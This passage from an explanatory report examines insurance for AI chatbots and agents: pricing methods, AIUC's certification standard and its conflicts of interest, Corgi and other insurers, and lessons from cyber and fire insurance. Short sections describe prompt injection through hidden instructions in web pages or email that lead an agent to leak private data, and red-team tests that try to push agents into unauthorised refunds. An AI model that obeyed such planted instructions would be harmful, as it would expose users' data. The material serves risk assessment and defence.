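| A harmful or false statement by one company's chatbot | Roughly, because the size is familiar but the frequency is uncertain |
| Mistaken payments or deletions by an agent | Yes, if the company limits what the agent can do and records its actions |
| Copyright claims over how a developer trained its model | Poorly, because there are few cases and one alone cost Anthropic $1.5 billion |
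| The same fault at thousands of customers | Only with a low cap on the total |

The third point is already true on a small scale. CSIS puts the highest limits from specialist insurers at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would be more than enough for the hardware shop. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030, but only if they share data and agree on standards, which competitors often have little reason to do. The market could therefore cover most deployers' ordinary mistakes for years without covering the loss that insurers fear most.

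### Pricing from tests and activity records

Newer pricing methods take into account the customer's AI system, not only past claims. Munich Re already prices cover for some models this way. According to the Geneva Association, the insurer has experts examine the model, bases the price on the model's error rate, and can pay when the model underperforms even if nobody sues. One such policy insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool. This approach suits tools that make many similar decisions which people can check later.

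Trout and colleagues propose a more general formula. It multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability per use and by the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and the risk of shared losses, and adds a profit margin.

Suppose a company's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a year. Tests show a harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000, one harmful answer in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000. The company can expect one claim every ten years, or an average of $5,000 a year. The insurer takes off 20 percent for good safeguards, then adds 50 percent because the company gives financial advice, then adds 20 percent for shared losses. That makes $7,200, and a profit margin of 10 percent of the premium brings the premium to $8,000.

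The least certain number here is the share of harmful answers that lead to claims. Insurers can count harmful answers in tests, but they can't tell from those tests how many customers will act on one, suffer harm and find a lawyer. If the true share is one in 20, the premium should be $40,000. The adjustment for shared losses is almost as uncertain. In the example of 1,000 policies that depended on one model, the insurer would have had to multiply the price by six.

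Showing that a chatbot rarely fails takes a very large number of tests. If it gets through 1,000 test conversations without a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about three in 1,000 conversations, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a year, that would mean up to 300 harmful answers. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, an insurer would need about 30,000 test conversations without a harmful answer, and the test questions would have to resemble those that real customers ask.

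General benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are even less useful. Gallagher Re has argued that they do not predict losses in deployment. Trout and colleagues consider them good for a first look and for spotting trends, but not for pricing a particular system. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar ability. The results varied widely, apparently because the developers had used different safeguards. Companies that deploy the same model can also add very different safeguards, but the benchmark score would be the same for all of them.

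An insurer could price an AI agent's risk using its activity records, which list the tools the agent used, in what order, and whether a person approved each step. Suppose two agents each take 10,000 actions a year and get one wrong. One issues refunds averaging $100, and the other pays suppliers an average of $20,000. A price based on the number of actions would be the same for both, but the second agent's expected loss is 200 times larger. The records would also show whether the company actually requires approval for large payments, which a yearly questionnaire cannot do.

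An agent's permissions can also help an insurer judge its risk. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, read untrusted material and send messages outside the company. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email and trick such an agent into sending out the data. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks the attack, and an insurer can check for them before it sells a policy. Leung and colleagues found no product that appeared to price this risk directly.

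AI developers and cloud companies already have much of this information. Trout and colleagues want them to share it with insurers, including how much a customer uses a model, which tools its agents call and whether it has switched off the safety filters. Small customers could then get a price without an expensive audit. But activity records work best when the loss is money or data. They can show that a chatbot made a false statement about a rival, but not what a jury would award for it.

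Records also matter after a loss. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model until they can price shared losses. To apply that exclusion, an insurer has to establish whether the model or the customer's own set-up caused the harm. It might have to run the same question through the model without the customer's instructions and check the documents the chatbot used. Trout and colleagues accept that few claims will be large enough to justify this work. On a $5,000 claim against a hardware shop, the investigation could easily cost more than the claim. The insurer would then have to either pay for a loss it may have excluded or refuse without knowing the cause.

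## What do AIUC, Corgi and other AI insurers demand of their customers?

Specialist AI insurers try to learn how a customer's system behaves before they sell a policy. Checking at that stage costs less than investigating after a loss. The checks vary widely in depth. AIUC tests an AI agent with hostile prompts before certifying it, while outside auditors read the vendor's policies, code and logs. Corgi can quote a price in minutes from documents a start-up already has.

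### Whose money backs an AIUC policy

Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang launched AIUC publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Another investor was Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, where Kvist had been an early product hire. Dattani had worked on insurance at McKinsey and then helped run METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). By September 2026 AIUC had raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

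Other insurers' capital, not that money, pays the claims on AIUC's policies. AIUC's founders set it up as a managing general agent, which designs and sells policies that other insurers back. Dattani explained the arrangement in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Nathan Labenz, had invested in AIUC. The partner insurers pay AIUC based on their profit from its policies, so it earns little or nothing after large losses.

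These partners are hard to identify. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC claimed at its launch that its policies covered losses of up to $50 million and had the backing of "the world's most trusted insurers", but it did not name them. More recent cover runs through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers take shares of a risk, so this still doesn't identify who pays.

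The $50 million limit is high for AI insurance but low compared with the losses AIUC warns about. According to Neely, the company's premise is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. The policy would leave the vendor or its customers to cover the other $150 million.

AIUC's best-known policy, from February 2026, insures ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents. It covers data leaks and financial losses that hallucinations cause, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The policy could be the first only for AI agents, because Munich Re was insuring AI models years earlier.

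ElevenLabs sells its technology to other businesses, as do most of the companies AIUC deals with. Trout, Dattani and Kvist explain in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* why such vendors want insurance. Microsoft began promising to cover copyright claims against its customers in late 2023, and OpenAI, Adobe and others followed within months. A small vendor has too little money for such a promise to mean much, so it buys insurance to back the promise. To get the insurance, it has to adopt the safeguards the insurer requires.

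Labenz offered a small piece of evidence for this. Andrew Lee was launching Tasklet, an agent platform that sponsored the episode. He told Labenz that its agents had behaved well so far, but he still wanted insurance, if only to show prospective corporate customers. If many vendors think this way, AIUC has influence over companies that are well placed to prevent harm.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC publishes its requirements as a standard called AIUC-1, and updates it every quarter. It sent the version of 15 July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. That version has 51 requirements in six groups:

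| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Stop the agent from showing one customer's data to another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authority |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent dangerous advice and answers outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations and unauthorised use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan what to do if a false answer costs a customer a lot of money |
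| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons |

AIUC illustrates the requirements with the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The vendor has to show settings that restrict which payment tools the agent can use, limits on the rate or value of its transactions, and records of each tool use. A tester then tries to make the agent issue a refund it shouldn't. If the tester succeeds, the vendor fixes the problem and the tester tries again.

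Some of the safeguards a buyer might expect are optional. The standard covers human oversight, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026). But AIUC's submission describes human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control. It also treats it as optional to flag risky answers for human review or to provide a way to intervene while the agent is running. A vendor can therefore hold the certificate even if nobody reviews its agent's actions beforehand.

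Vendors can meet other requirements largely through documentation. The two on society require a vendor to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society controls, because documents alone can satisfy some of them.

The requirements also set no maximum failure rate. Kvist told Labenz that much of the standard is about disclosure, since a hospital and a retailer may reasonably accept different risks. This is sensible, but two certified agents may fail at very different rates, so anyone who relies on the certificate needs to read the test results in the report behind it.

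Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to submit, and with which tools and data. (AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July, but for the Board's own glossary.) If a bank buys a certified agent and connects it to its payment system, the auditors have not examined that combination. AIUC itself told the Board that a vendor's certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly set up and controlled. Kvist said in 2025 that AIUC was experimenting with certifying individual deployments, for vendors whose customers wanted that extra assurance.

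### Getting the certificate and keeping it

Descriptions by AIUC, its auditors and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped to develop the standard, give roughly this process:

1. AIUC compares the vendor's existing safeguards with the standard, which it says it can do within a day.
2. AIUC's staff help the vendor to fill the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the system for hallucinations, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and other failures. The audit firm Sensiba puts the number of hostile prompts in the thousands.
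4. An outside auditor that AIUC has accredited examines the vendor's policies, code, settings and logs. Schellman was the first such firm, and the British standards company BSI now audits operational controls too.
5. AIUC reviews the results and issues a certificate for 12 months.
6. AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every three months.

AIUC-1 certification takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer service agents. Kvist confirmed to Labenz that prices ranged from five figures to six, depending mainly on how much there was to test. A supplier with 1,000 shops as customers could cover a $50,000 fee by adding $50 a year to each shop's bill. A supplier with 20 shops would have to add $2,500 to each, and most suppliers that small would probably go without certification.

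Certification seems to change small vendors more than large ones. AIUC's largest customer, with thousands of employees, needed only a few hours from its engineers or security staff, mainly to collect evidence of what it already did. The smallest had two or three employees when it started, and AIUC had to help it set up the required security measures. These are Dattani's own examples, but they fit the theory that liability alone gives companies with few assets too little reason to take care.

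According to Fin, the vendor must undergo the quarterly tests to keep its certificate valid. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to appoint testers to check for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, hallucinations and misuse of tools. But the requirements do not set a score at which the vendor would lose its certificate, or link the results to its insurance.

A bad test result would affect cover only if the insurance policy itself had a term that suspended cover or raised the premium. Without one, a vendor whose agent did badly on a test four months into the policy would remain insured until renewal. The vendor would still have some reason to fix the agent, because customers might ask for the latest results, as Zeltser tells them to.

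A vendor can also change its system between tests. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a new model version, a new tool or wider permissions should prompt a review of the affected controls. Under AIUC-1, the vendor itself documents which changes need formal approval and tests those changes before release. If it switches to a new model the week after a quarterly test, almost three months may pass before anyone outside the company tests the changed system.

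It is also unclear how much certification would lower the premium. Kvist suggested to Goldman that agents that pass the audit "could get better terms", much as drivers pay less for cars with airbags, but neither he nor Dattani put a figure on the discount in their 2025 interviews. If certification cost $50,000 and cut the premium by $10,000, for example, the discount would not justify it. Vendors would get certified to win contracts, and would care about safety only to the extent that their customers read the report.

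### Do certified agents fail less often?

The only numbers AIUC's founders offered Labenz came from their own tests. In the first round, some kinds of attack succeeded up to 25 percent of the time. After AIUC helped the vendor add filters or monitoring, those rates often fell by 90 percent.

That would be a large improvement, from 25 successful attacks in 100 to two or three, but it would make little difference to a determined attacker. If each attempt has a 2.5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The improvement would help more against mistakes that nobody is trying to cause, provided the tests covered them.

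Part of the fall may also reflect what AIUC chose to measure. It found the weaknesses, helped to repair them and then tested again. Labenz raised this problem with the founders, citing the paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, which found that human attackers could get past almost every defence once they could adapt to it. Kvist replied that AIUC adds newly discovered attacks to its quarterly tests, and conceded that deciding when to stop testing was a judgement call. Both points are fair, but a buyer still doesn't know how a certified agent would cope with an attack that AIUC had not thought of.

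A better test would have outsiders attack certified and uncertified agents of the same kind with methods new to both. Even that comparison could overstate the benefit of AIUC's certification, because vendors that volunteer for an audit were probably more careful to begin with, like the drivers who let an insurer track them. Testing the same agents before and after certification, again with new attacks, would mostly solve this problem.

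Insurance claims would be more convincing still, since they measure harm. But Leung and colleagues found no published loss history, and it may take years of claims to show whether certification works. If ordinary vendors each had a claim every five years on average, and certification halved that rate, AIUC would expect 50 certified vendors to have five claims a year instead of ten. But even if certification did nothing, about one year in 15 would have five claims or fewer by chance. AIUC would need several years in a row with few claims to show that certification worked, and the agents would have changed greatly by then.

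### The firm that writes the test and sells the policy

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, helps vendors prepare, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC-1 repeatedly calls for testing by "expert third parties", and AIUC does the recurring tests itself. It is a separate company from the vendor, but the vendor pays it.

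The usual comparison for AIUC's auditors is with credit rating agencies, which companies paid to rate their bonds. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could try another. AIUC's auditors face similar pressure, because each vendor picks its own auditor and the auditors compete for repeat business.

Kvist answers that AIUC loses money if it certifies badly. He told Labenz that a rating agency such as Moody's had only trust at stake, whereas AIUC's pay depends on the losses of the companies it insures. Stan finds this more convincing than a voluntary code, because someone has to be willing to lose money if the controls fail. But most of that money belongs to the partner insurers, so the strength of Kvist's defence depends on how much of a loss AIUC bears.

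Suppose a careless vendor offers AIUC $80,000 a year for certification. AIUC also receives a fifth of the profit on all the policies it sells, and that share is normally $400,000. The vendor's agent has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million claim, which would wipe out the profit. If AIUC certifies and insures the vendor, it loses an expected $20,000 of its profit share. It still comes out $60,000 ahead on average, while its partners' expected claims rise by $500,000.

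The calculation changes if the partners would abandon AIUC after such a claim, as Kvist says they would. If AIUC's future business is worth $10 million to its owners, a 5 percent chance of losing it adds $500,000 to their expected cost, and they should turn the vendor away. AIUC therefore has a strong reason to certify honestly, but mostly to protect its reputation among insurers and only slightly to protect its share of the profit, which makes it more like Moody's than Kvist suggests.

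It may still be a better safeguard than the rating agencies had. AIUC's partners are professionals who see every claim and can compare it with the test results. They can also refuse to renew the arrangement, or commission their own tests before agreeing to high limits. But they may learn slowly, because the careless vendor in the example would cause no claim in 19 years out of 20, and its certificate would look sound in those years.

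The defence fails for a vendor that buys the certificate without the insurance, because AIUC and its partners pay nothing if that vendor's agent goes wrong. Dattani told Labenz that almost every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, but that some uses may not need insurance. Stan says certification and insurance come together, with customers of a certified agent insured through Lloyd's. If AIUC sold every certificate that way, someone would have money at risk each time, up to the policy limit. But in 2025 the founders described two products that many of the same companies would want.

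AIUC also warned in its submission to the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few testing firms or methods can create "correlated false confidence". The company disclosed its commercial interest and recommended that banks be free to use other frameworks. The warning applies to AIUC's own insurance too. If its tests miss a certain kind of failure, they will miss it in every agent it certifies, and its partners could insure hundreds of vendors with the same hidden fault.

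### What Corgi asks

Nico Laqua and Emily Yuan founded Corgi in 2024 to insure start-ups. It raised $108 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $630 million. After three more rounds, its reported valuation in late July was about $5.2 billion, according to Recamara in *Corgi launches admitted carrier*. People familiar with the company told Forbes that its annualised revenue would reach $450 million by the end of the year, up from $40 million in January.

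Corgi often describes itself as a licensed insurance carrier, as in Insurance Business' *Corgi lands carrier approval to scale AI-powered startup insurance*, and its AI cover for start-ups is part of that business. Recamara explains that Corgi has insured start-ups through the Arizona-chartered Technology Risk Retention Group. A risk retention group is an insurer owned by its policyholders, and it can sell them only liability insurance. If it becomes insolvent, no state guaranty fund pays claims, although one normally would for an ordinary licensed insurer.

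This is a particular concern for AI losses because many of the group's members probably build on the same few models. If those models shared a fault, the companies it hit would also own the insurer that has to pay. A hospital that asks a start-up for proof of insurance has good reason to check which Corgi company issued the policy.

In August, Corgi announced a new insurer, Corgi Insurance Company, whose policies can qualify for guaranty fund protection. Its first products include cover for restaurants, salons, dry cleaners, small apartment buildings and technology companies. Corgi originally sold directly to founders to avoid brokers, but *Corgi expands product lines* (Sellers, 2026) reported in November that Josh LaRiccia hoped to reach such businesses through brokers. LaRiccia had joined Corgi three weeks earlier after two decades in underwriting. Corgi had also hired a former lawyer for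 the US House Financial Services Committee to shape federal policy on AI insurance, according to *Corgi hires former House committee counsel for federal AI policy push* (Lisay, 2026).

Corgi's AI cover, launched in May, comes mainly as an endorsement numbered CORG-TECH-0038. The customer chooses from a list of modules, each with its own limit and retention, the part of a loss that the customer pays first. The modules, listed in Artificial Lawyer's *Corgi Launches AI Liability Insurance* (2026), include biased decisions, hallucination and defamation, misuse of training data, attacks that corrupt a model's data, deepfakes, bodily injury by autonomous AI, interruptions of service, intellectual property, and the cost of regulatory investigations. Corgi also covers civil fines where the law allows.

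Laqua told Artificial Lawyer, "Where the liability is, we cover", but the endorsement applies only to the modules a customer has chosen. If the company that supplied the hardware shop's chatbot bought the hallucination and defamation module but not the one for bodily injury, it would probably be covered when the chatbot libelled a rival shop, but might not be when the chatbot's advice burned a customer's lungs. ISO's CG 40 48 does the reverse, excluding the libel but not the injury. Even with the bodily injury module, the supplier would need to check whether Corgi counts a chatbot that only gives advice as "autonomous".

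Corgi's press release presents the choice of modules as a way for customers to pay only for what they need. That choice also invites adverse selection, because a vendor that knows its chatbot makes things up will choose the hallucination module, while a vendor with a well-tested chatbot may skip it. Corgi can correct for this if it can tell the two vendors apart.

Corgi's *What insurance do AI startups need and which companies provide it* promises a quote in under ten minutes and a policy the same day, and Sacra's *Corgi's Fast Underwriting Wins Startups* says pricing takes about 30 seconds. Corgi's software can draw on the applicant's email address, its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, its investor presentation, its code repository and its SOC 2 report (an auditor's account of its general security controls). Recamara adds details of the applicant's cloud systems.

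These sources give a lot of information about whether a start-up protects its passwords, but much less about whether its agent behaves safely. Zeltser notes that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, which AIUC-1 is supposed to cover. A code repository might show that a vendor has installed a filter for dangerous answers, but not how many dangerous answers get past it. Corgi could still use the information to charge careful companies less, and software can read far more code in 30 seconds than a human underwriter can. But Corgi would be rewarding good computer security in general, which may or may not go with safe AI.

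According to Sacra, founders often need cover quickly to sign a lease or close a sale, and Corgi can issue proof of insurance at once. Cover bought for this reason is less likely to change a customer's conduct. Suppose a bank requires a chatbot vendor to have AI liability cover. The vendor can spend up to ten weeks and $50,000 or more on AIUC's certification, or buy a policy from Corgi that afternoon. If the bank accepts either, most vendors will choose Corgi. The bank would be better protected financially, but the chatbot would be the same. To change the chatbot, the bank would have to ask for the test results as well as the insurance.

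Corgi has one advantage over AIUC. Its group carries the insurance risk in its own companies, including its own reinsurers, so it loses money more directly when it misjudges a customer. But those losses may not come soon enough for it to correct its mistakes, because its revenue has grown tenfold within a year and it will have collected many premiums before the corresponding claims arrive.

### Other ways to insure AI

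Under aiSure, Munich Re's cover for models that underperform, the insurer and the model's seller first agree on a performance target. If the seller guarantees that its tool will read invoices correctly 98 percent of the time, and the measured rate is 95 percent, the seller owes its customers compensation and the insurance pays for it.

| | AIUC | Corgi | Munich Re's aiSure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | Losses from failures such as hallucinations and data leaks | Claims under the AI modules the customer chose | Measured performance below an agreed target |
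| Limit | Up to $50 million | Separate for each module | Agreed in each contract |
| Evidence before sale | For certification: hostile tests, policies, code, settings and logs | Company documents, SOC 2 report, code and cloud data | Experts' examination of the model and its error rate |
| Later checks | Tests at least every three months | None announced | Performance measured against the target |
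| Who pays claims | Partner insurers | Corgi's own companies | Munich Re |

Of the three, aiSure ties the price most closely to the system's quality, so the vendor saves money by reducing the model's errors before the sale. Munich Re also uses its own capital, and no separate firm earns a fee for approving the model. But "performance" would be very hard to define for a chatbot that talks to the public about anything in a shop. A 98 percent target would also count a dangerous answer about cleaning products the same as a wrong opening time.

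HSB, another Munich Re company, sells AI cover to small businesses. It can hardly afford to audit each one, but it could charge less if a business limited what its chatbot may discuss, which an inspector could confirm by asking the chatbot a few questions. Inspecting the chatbot's supplier would be more useful, because HSB could then insure the supplier's customers without inspecting each one.

Armilla assesses the customer's model before it offers insurance, so it could reward better systems in much the same way as AIUC. Such an assessment affects customers' conduct most if the insurer can refuse cover, because a customer that fails then has to improve the model or go uninsured. The assessment needs to be repeated when the model changes.

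Testudo covers litigation over generative AI and collects data on such lawsuits. An insurer can use this data to see which industries and uses attract claims, and charging more for the riskiest uses would discourage them. But Testudo couldn't tell from the number of lawsuits over recruitment software, for example, which suppliers test for bias. It would need to examine the systems themselves to charge careful suppliers less.

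Harbor monitors AI agents while they work. *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Daniel Elechiguerra founded it with three Stanford classmates, and describes the founders as betting that the agent economy lacks caution. Monitoring could catch changes that a company makes between AIUC's quarterly tests. If a company switched off human approval for large payments, an insurer monitoring the agent could know within a day. If the policy allowed it, the insurer could then raise the price or suspend cover until the company switched approval back on.

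Customers may not welcome this, since an agent's records can contain their own clients' private data, and few finance directors would want insurance that might stop midweek. Harbor is also a managing general agent, so the insurers behind it would have to trust it to report a customer's lapse even when Harbor might lose the customer as a result.

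## Did insurers make earlier technologies safer?

Cyber insurers tried most of these methods first, from questionnaires to software that scans customers' systems for weaknesses. Cyber insurance also developed as ordinary liability policies began to exclude cyber losses. People who expect insurers to govern AI therefore cite the record of cyber insurance, as do people who doubt that they will.

### From niche policy to separate market

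The first cyber policies appeared in the mid-to-late 1990s. They covered lawsuits by customers or business partners over online content or data breaches, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a review for the Geneva Association. Limits were very low because underwriters had few claims to learn from.

A change in the law created much of the early demand for cyber insurance. In 2002 California passed the first US law that made companies report breaches of personal information, and people who learned of a breach could sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that class actions were often the largest direct cost of a breach. In 2015, one study put the average breached company's legal bill at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying victims.

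Meanwhile ISO, which later wrote the AI forms, was adding endorsements that removed electronic data and cyber losses from CGL policies. Breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 then gave insurers loss data they could use to set premiums. CSIS says the cyber insurance market became mainstream in the late 2010s, about twenty years after the first policies, and that if AI cover grows at the same pace, it will not reach full scale until 2046. Global cyber premiums rose from under $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $16 billion in 2025.

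Even now, cyber insurers mainly reach large companies. In North America and Europe, 60 to 70 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion buy cyber cover, but only 10 to 20 percent of those with revenue between $10 million and $100 million do. Insurers can set conditions only for companies that apply for cover, so if AI cover spreads the same way, they will have the least influence over small deployers.

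### Why critics think it failed as a regulator

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to work out how to expand the cyber insurance market. The department hoped insurers would study their claims, find out which precautions worked, and offer discounts to companies that took them. Daniel Schwarcz, who like Abraham criticizes the regulation thesis, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity policy scholar at Tufts University, argue that the market grew but insurers did almost none of this.

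Insurers mostly judged applicants by questionnaire. *The Strategic Potential of Cyber Insurance* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, gives sample questions such as "Do you encrypt private or sensitive data on your networks?" A company can truthfully answer yes and still encrypt its data badly. It can also use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but forget to switch it on for a few old accounts.

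According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers then set the premium by the customer's revenue and industry, so better security did not lower it. The best test of this is by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, whose results Pain and Romanosky report. Ning combined records from one of the largest US brokers, covering policies sold between 2019 and 2022, with data on past incidents and security scores from firms that scan companies' systems from outside. For 2021 and 2022, Ning could also distinguish companies that meant to apply for cover from those that obtained it.

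Applicants' own answers about their security helped predict whether they got cover. The outside scores did not, although such scores are useful for predicting incidents. They also made no meaningful difference to the premium. Insurers limited their risk mainly by capping how much cover they sold. This supports Schwarcz and Wolff's central point, though the data come from a single broker and often only large insurers could get the scores. Practice may have improved since. An adviser at CyberCube, which models cyber risk, told CIO Dive that insurers now put more emphasis on security controls.

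*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) partly blames competition. Brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments light, and an insurer that insists on a thorough one may lose the sale. Recent prices fit this account. Total US cyber premiums fell 7 percent in 2024 while the number of policies fell only 0.03 percent, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), another Washington think tank. The average policy therefore became about 7 percent cheaper, though some of that may reflect lower limits. Alger (2026) reports in *Top 3 Cyber Insurance Incident Claims* that the rating agency AM Best found claims rose 40 percent as premiums fell.

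Insurers also learned little from their own claims. The lawyers they supply to manage a breach sometimes keep investigators' findings out of the written record in case a plaintiff obtains them, so the insurer may never find out which safeguards the victim had. Sasha Romanosky, of the RAND research institute, complained in Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers* that insurers already held customers' applications and later claims, and could have compared the two to see which precautions worked.

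In 2019 and 2020, a surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably financed the criminals, according to CSIS's summary of Schwarcz and Wolff's research. If a ransom costs $1 million and rebuilding the customer's systems costs $3 million, paying the ransom saves the insurer $2 million, but the money helps to fund attacks on other companies. The size of this effect is unknown, because CSIS doesn't say how much ransom money came from insurers, and uninsured companies pay ransoms too.

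### What changed after the ransomware losses

In an article replying to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout accepts much of this history but argues that cyber insurers have recently begun to solve their information problem. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the data. Trout also points out that insurers have agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors laptops and phones for signs of an attack.

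Multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of the six largest data breaches of 2024, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center. Insurers do enforce it; Allianz refused to cover an airport that lacked it for remote access, among other failings. Riedenstein credits nervous cyber insurers with making it standard, but technology companies and government agencies were also urging everyone to adopt it, so insurers deserve only part of the credit.

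Cyber insurers were also late to require better security. Competition kept their standards low while claims were few, and they could demand more only after heavy losses had made cover scarce. Trout and colleagues concede that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pushed for minimum requirements earlier, insurers might have spread the use of multi-factor authentication much sooner and reduced the surge in ransomware.

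Surveys suggest that insurers' demands change what companies buy. In one from 2024, 76 percent of companies with a cyber policy had spent more on security to apply for it. In another, 96 percent had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Sophos and Delinea, which ran these surveys, both sell security products, and a purchase doesn't show that a company became harder to attack. In a separate survey, nearly a third of respondents did not know that their policy came with free help to prevent attacks.

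Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable, because insurers keep total claims well below premiums. This addresses the worry that insurers cannot survive a fast-changing risk, but not the complaint that they fail to reduce it. An insurer can stay profitable by raising everyone's prices or selling each customer less cover, as Ning found insurers doing.

Allen accepts that cyber insurance failed as a regulator but is more hopeful about AI insurance. In the CSIS report, he argues that cyber insurers could not see inside their customers' systems, did not pool their incident data systematically, and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. AI insurers could do all three from the start. But insurers in Ning's study made little use of the better information they could already buy. Verification tools would help only if insurers had a reason to use them, and to keep using them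 when a rival offered cover without an inspection.

### Do insured companies suffer fewer breaches?

In June 2025 FDD (2025) wrote that cyber insurance underwriting was starting to improve security measurably. By May 2026 it had told the government that cyber insurance was failing to improve companies' behaviour. Few researchers have directly measured how cyber insurance affects breaches, so both views remain plausible.

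Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2025* (2025) reports that companies with separate cyber policies suffer fewer breaches than others. That could be true even if insurance prevented nothing. Suppose 500 careful companies each have a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year, and 500 careless ones each have a 10 percent chance. If insurers accept only the careful ones, insured companies will have a fifth as many breaches as uninsured ones. Selection can also make insurance look less effective than it is, because in Ning's data the riskier companies were more likely to buy cover.

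Ning also tested for moral hazard and found no evidence that buying cover led to worse security scores or more incidents. This isn't evidence that insurers reduced breaches, because their requirements may only have offset the carelessness that cover encourages, as Abraham and Schwarcz would expect.

Other researchers have asked whether the precautions that insurers favour are associated with fewer losses. Recamara reports in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* that the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' assessments of their own security with their claims. Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to suffer a serious one. If the others had a 10 percent chance in a year, for example, those that rehearsed had an 8.7 percent chance. But rehearsing mostly helps a company recover from a breach, so other precautions taken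 by the companies that rehearse probably explain part of the difference.

The economist Neil Gandal and co-authors studied just under 1,000 small and medium-sized British firms and found meaningful correlations between incidents and factors such as precautions and attempted attacks. Their data cover a single point in time, so a firm that took precautions because of a breach looks the same as one whose precautions came first. Aon's *Tackling Ransomware* uses the broker's data from 2021 to 2024 and finds a weaker link between security controls and ransomware at large clients than at smaller ones. Attackers often tailor an attack to a large company but get into small ones through common mistakes. An insurer's standard checklist may therefore help small companies most, though they seldom buy cover.

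An insurer could answer the question much better by comparing customers that renewed just before it began requiring multi-factor authentication with customers that renewed just after.

### Fire insurers and the UL mark

Fire insurers have a longer and better record. Trout recounts that as Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, they encouraged building in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment. When electricity created new fire hazards, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to study them, write standards and certify equipment. Insurers came to use the UL mark to decide whether to cover a product, and legislators later wrote the mark into law.

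Two years after UL was founded, fire underwriters set up the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts model fire codes. The codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. CSIS explains that almost all states and cities do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices accordingly. Once a code is adopted, building owners have to comply with it whichever insurer they use, even if they have no insurance.

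Fire insurers had an unusually good reason to pay for safety. Suppose a fire-resistant roof costs $1,000 and prevents $600 of expected damage to the owner's house and another $600 to the neighbours'. An owner considering only their own house would not buy it. An insurer that covers the whole street would save $1,200 in expected claims, so it could pay for the roof and still come out ahead.

In the late 1800s, insurers took years to discover that sprinklers reduced claims and to offer discounts for them. It is also hard to tell how much credit they deserve for improvements in fire safety, because other things were changing at the same time. Cities laid water mains and hired full-time firefighters, builders used more steel and concrete, and electric light replaced open flames. To separate these effects, a historian would have to compare fires in cities that adopted the codes early and late.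 Insurers have the strongest claim to credit for the standards themselves, which they paid for and largely wrote, though governments did much of the enforcing.

### Learning from anaesthetists' mistakes

American anaesthetists' malpractice premiums rose sharply in the 1970s. In response, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project, which Trout and colleagues offer as a model for AI. Insurers supplied their confidential files on closed claims, meaning claims they had finished with. The project looked for patterns in the files and recommended better practice based on what it found. Anaesthetists who adopted the recommendations paid 15 to 25 percent less in premiums.

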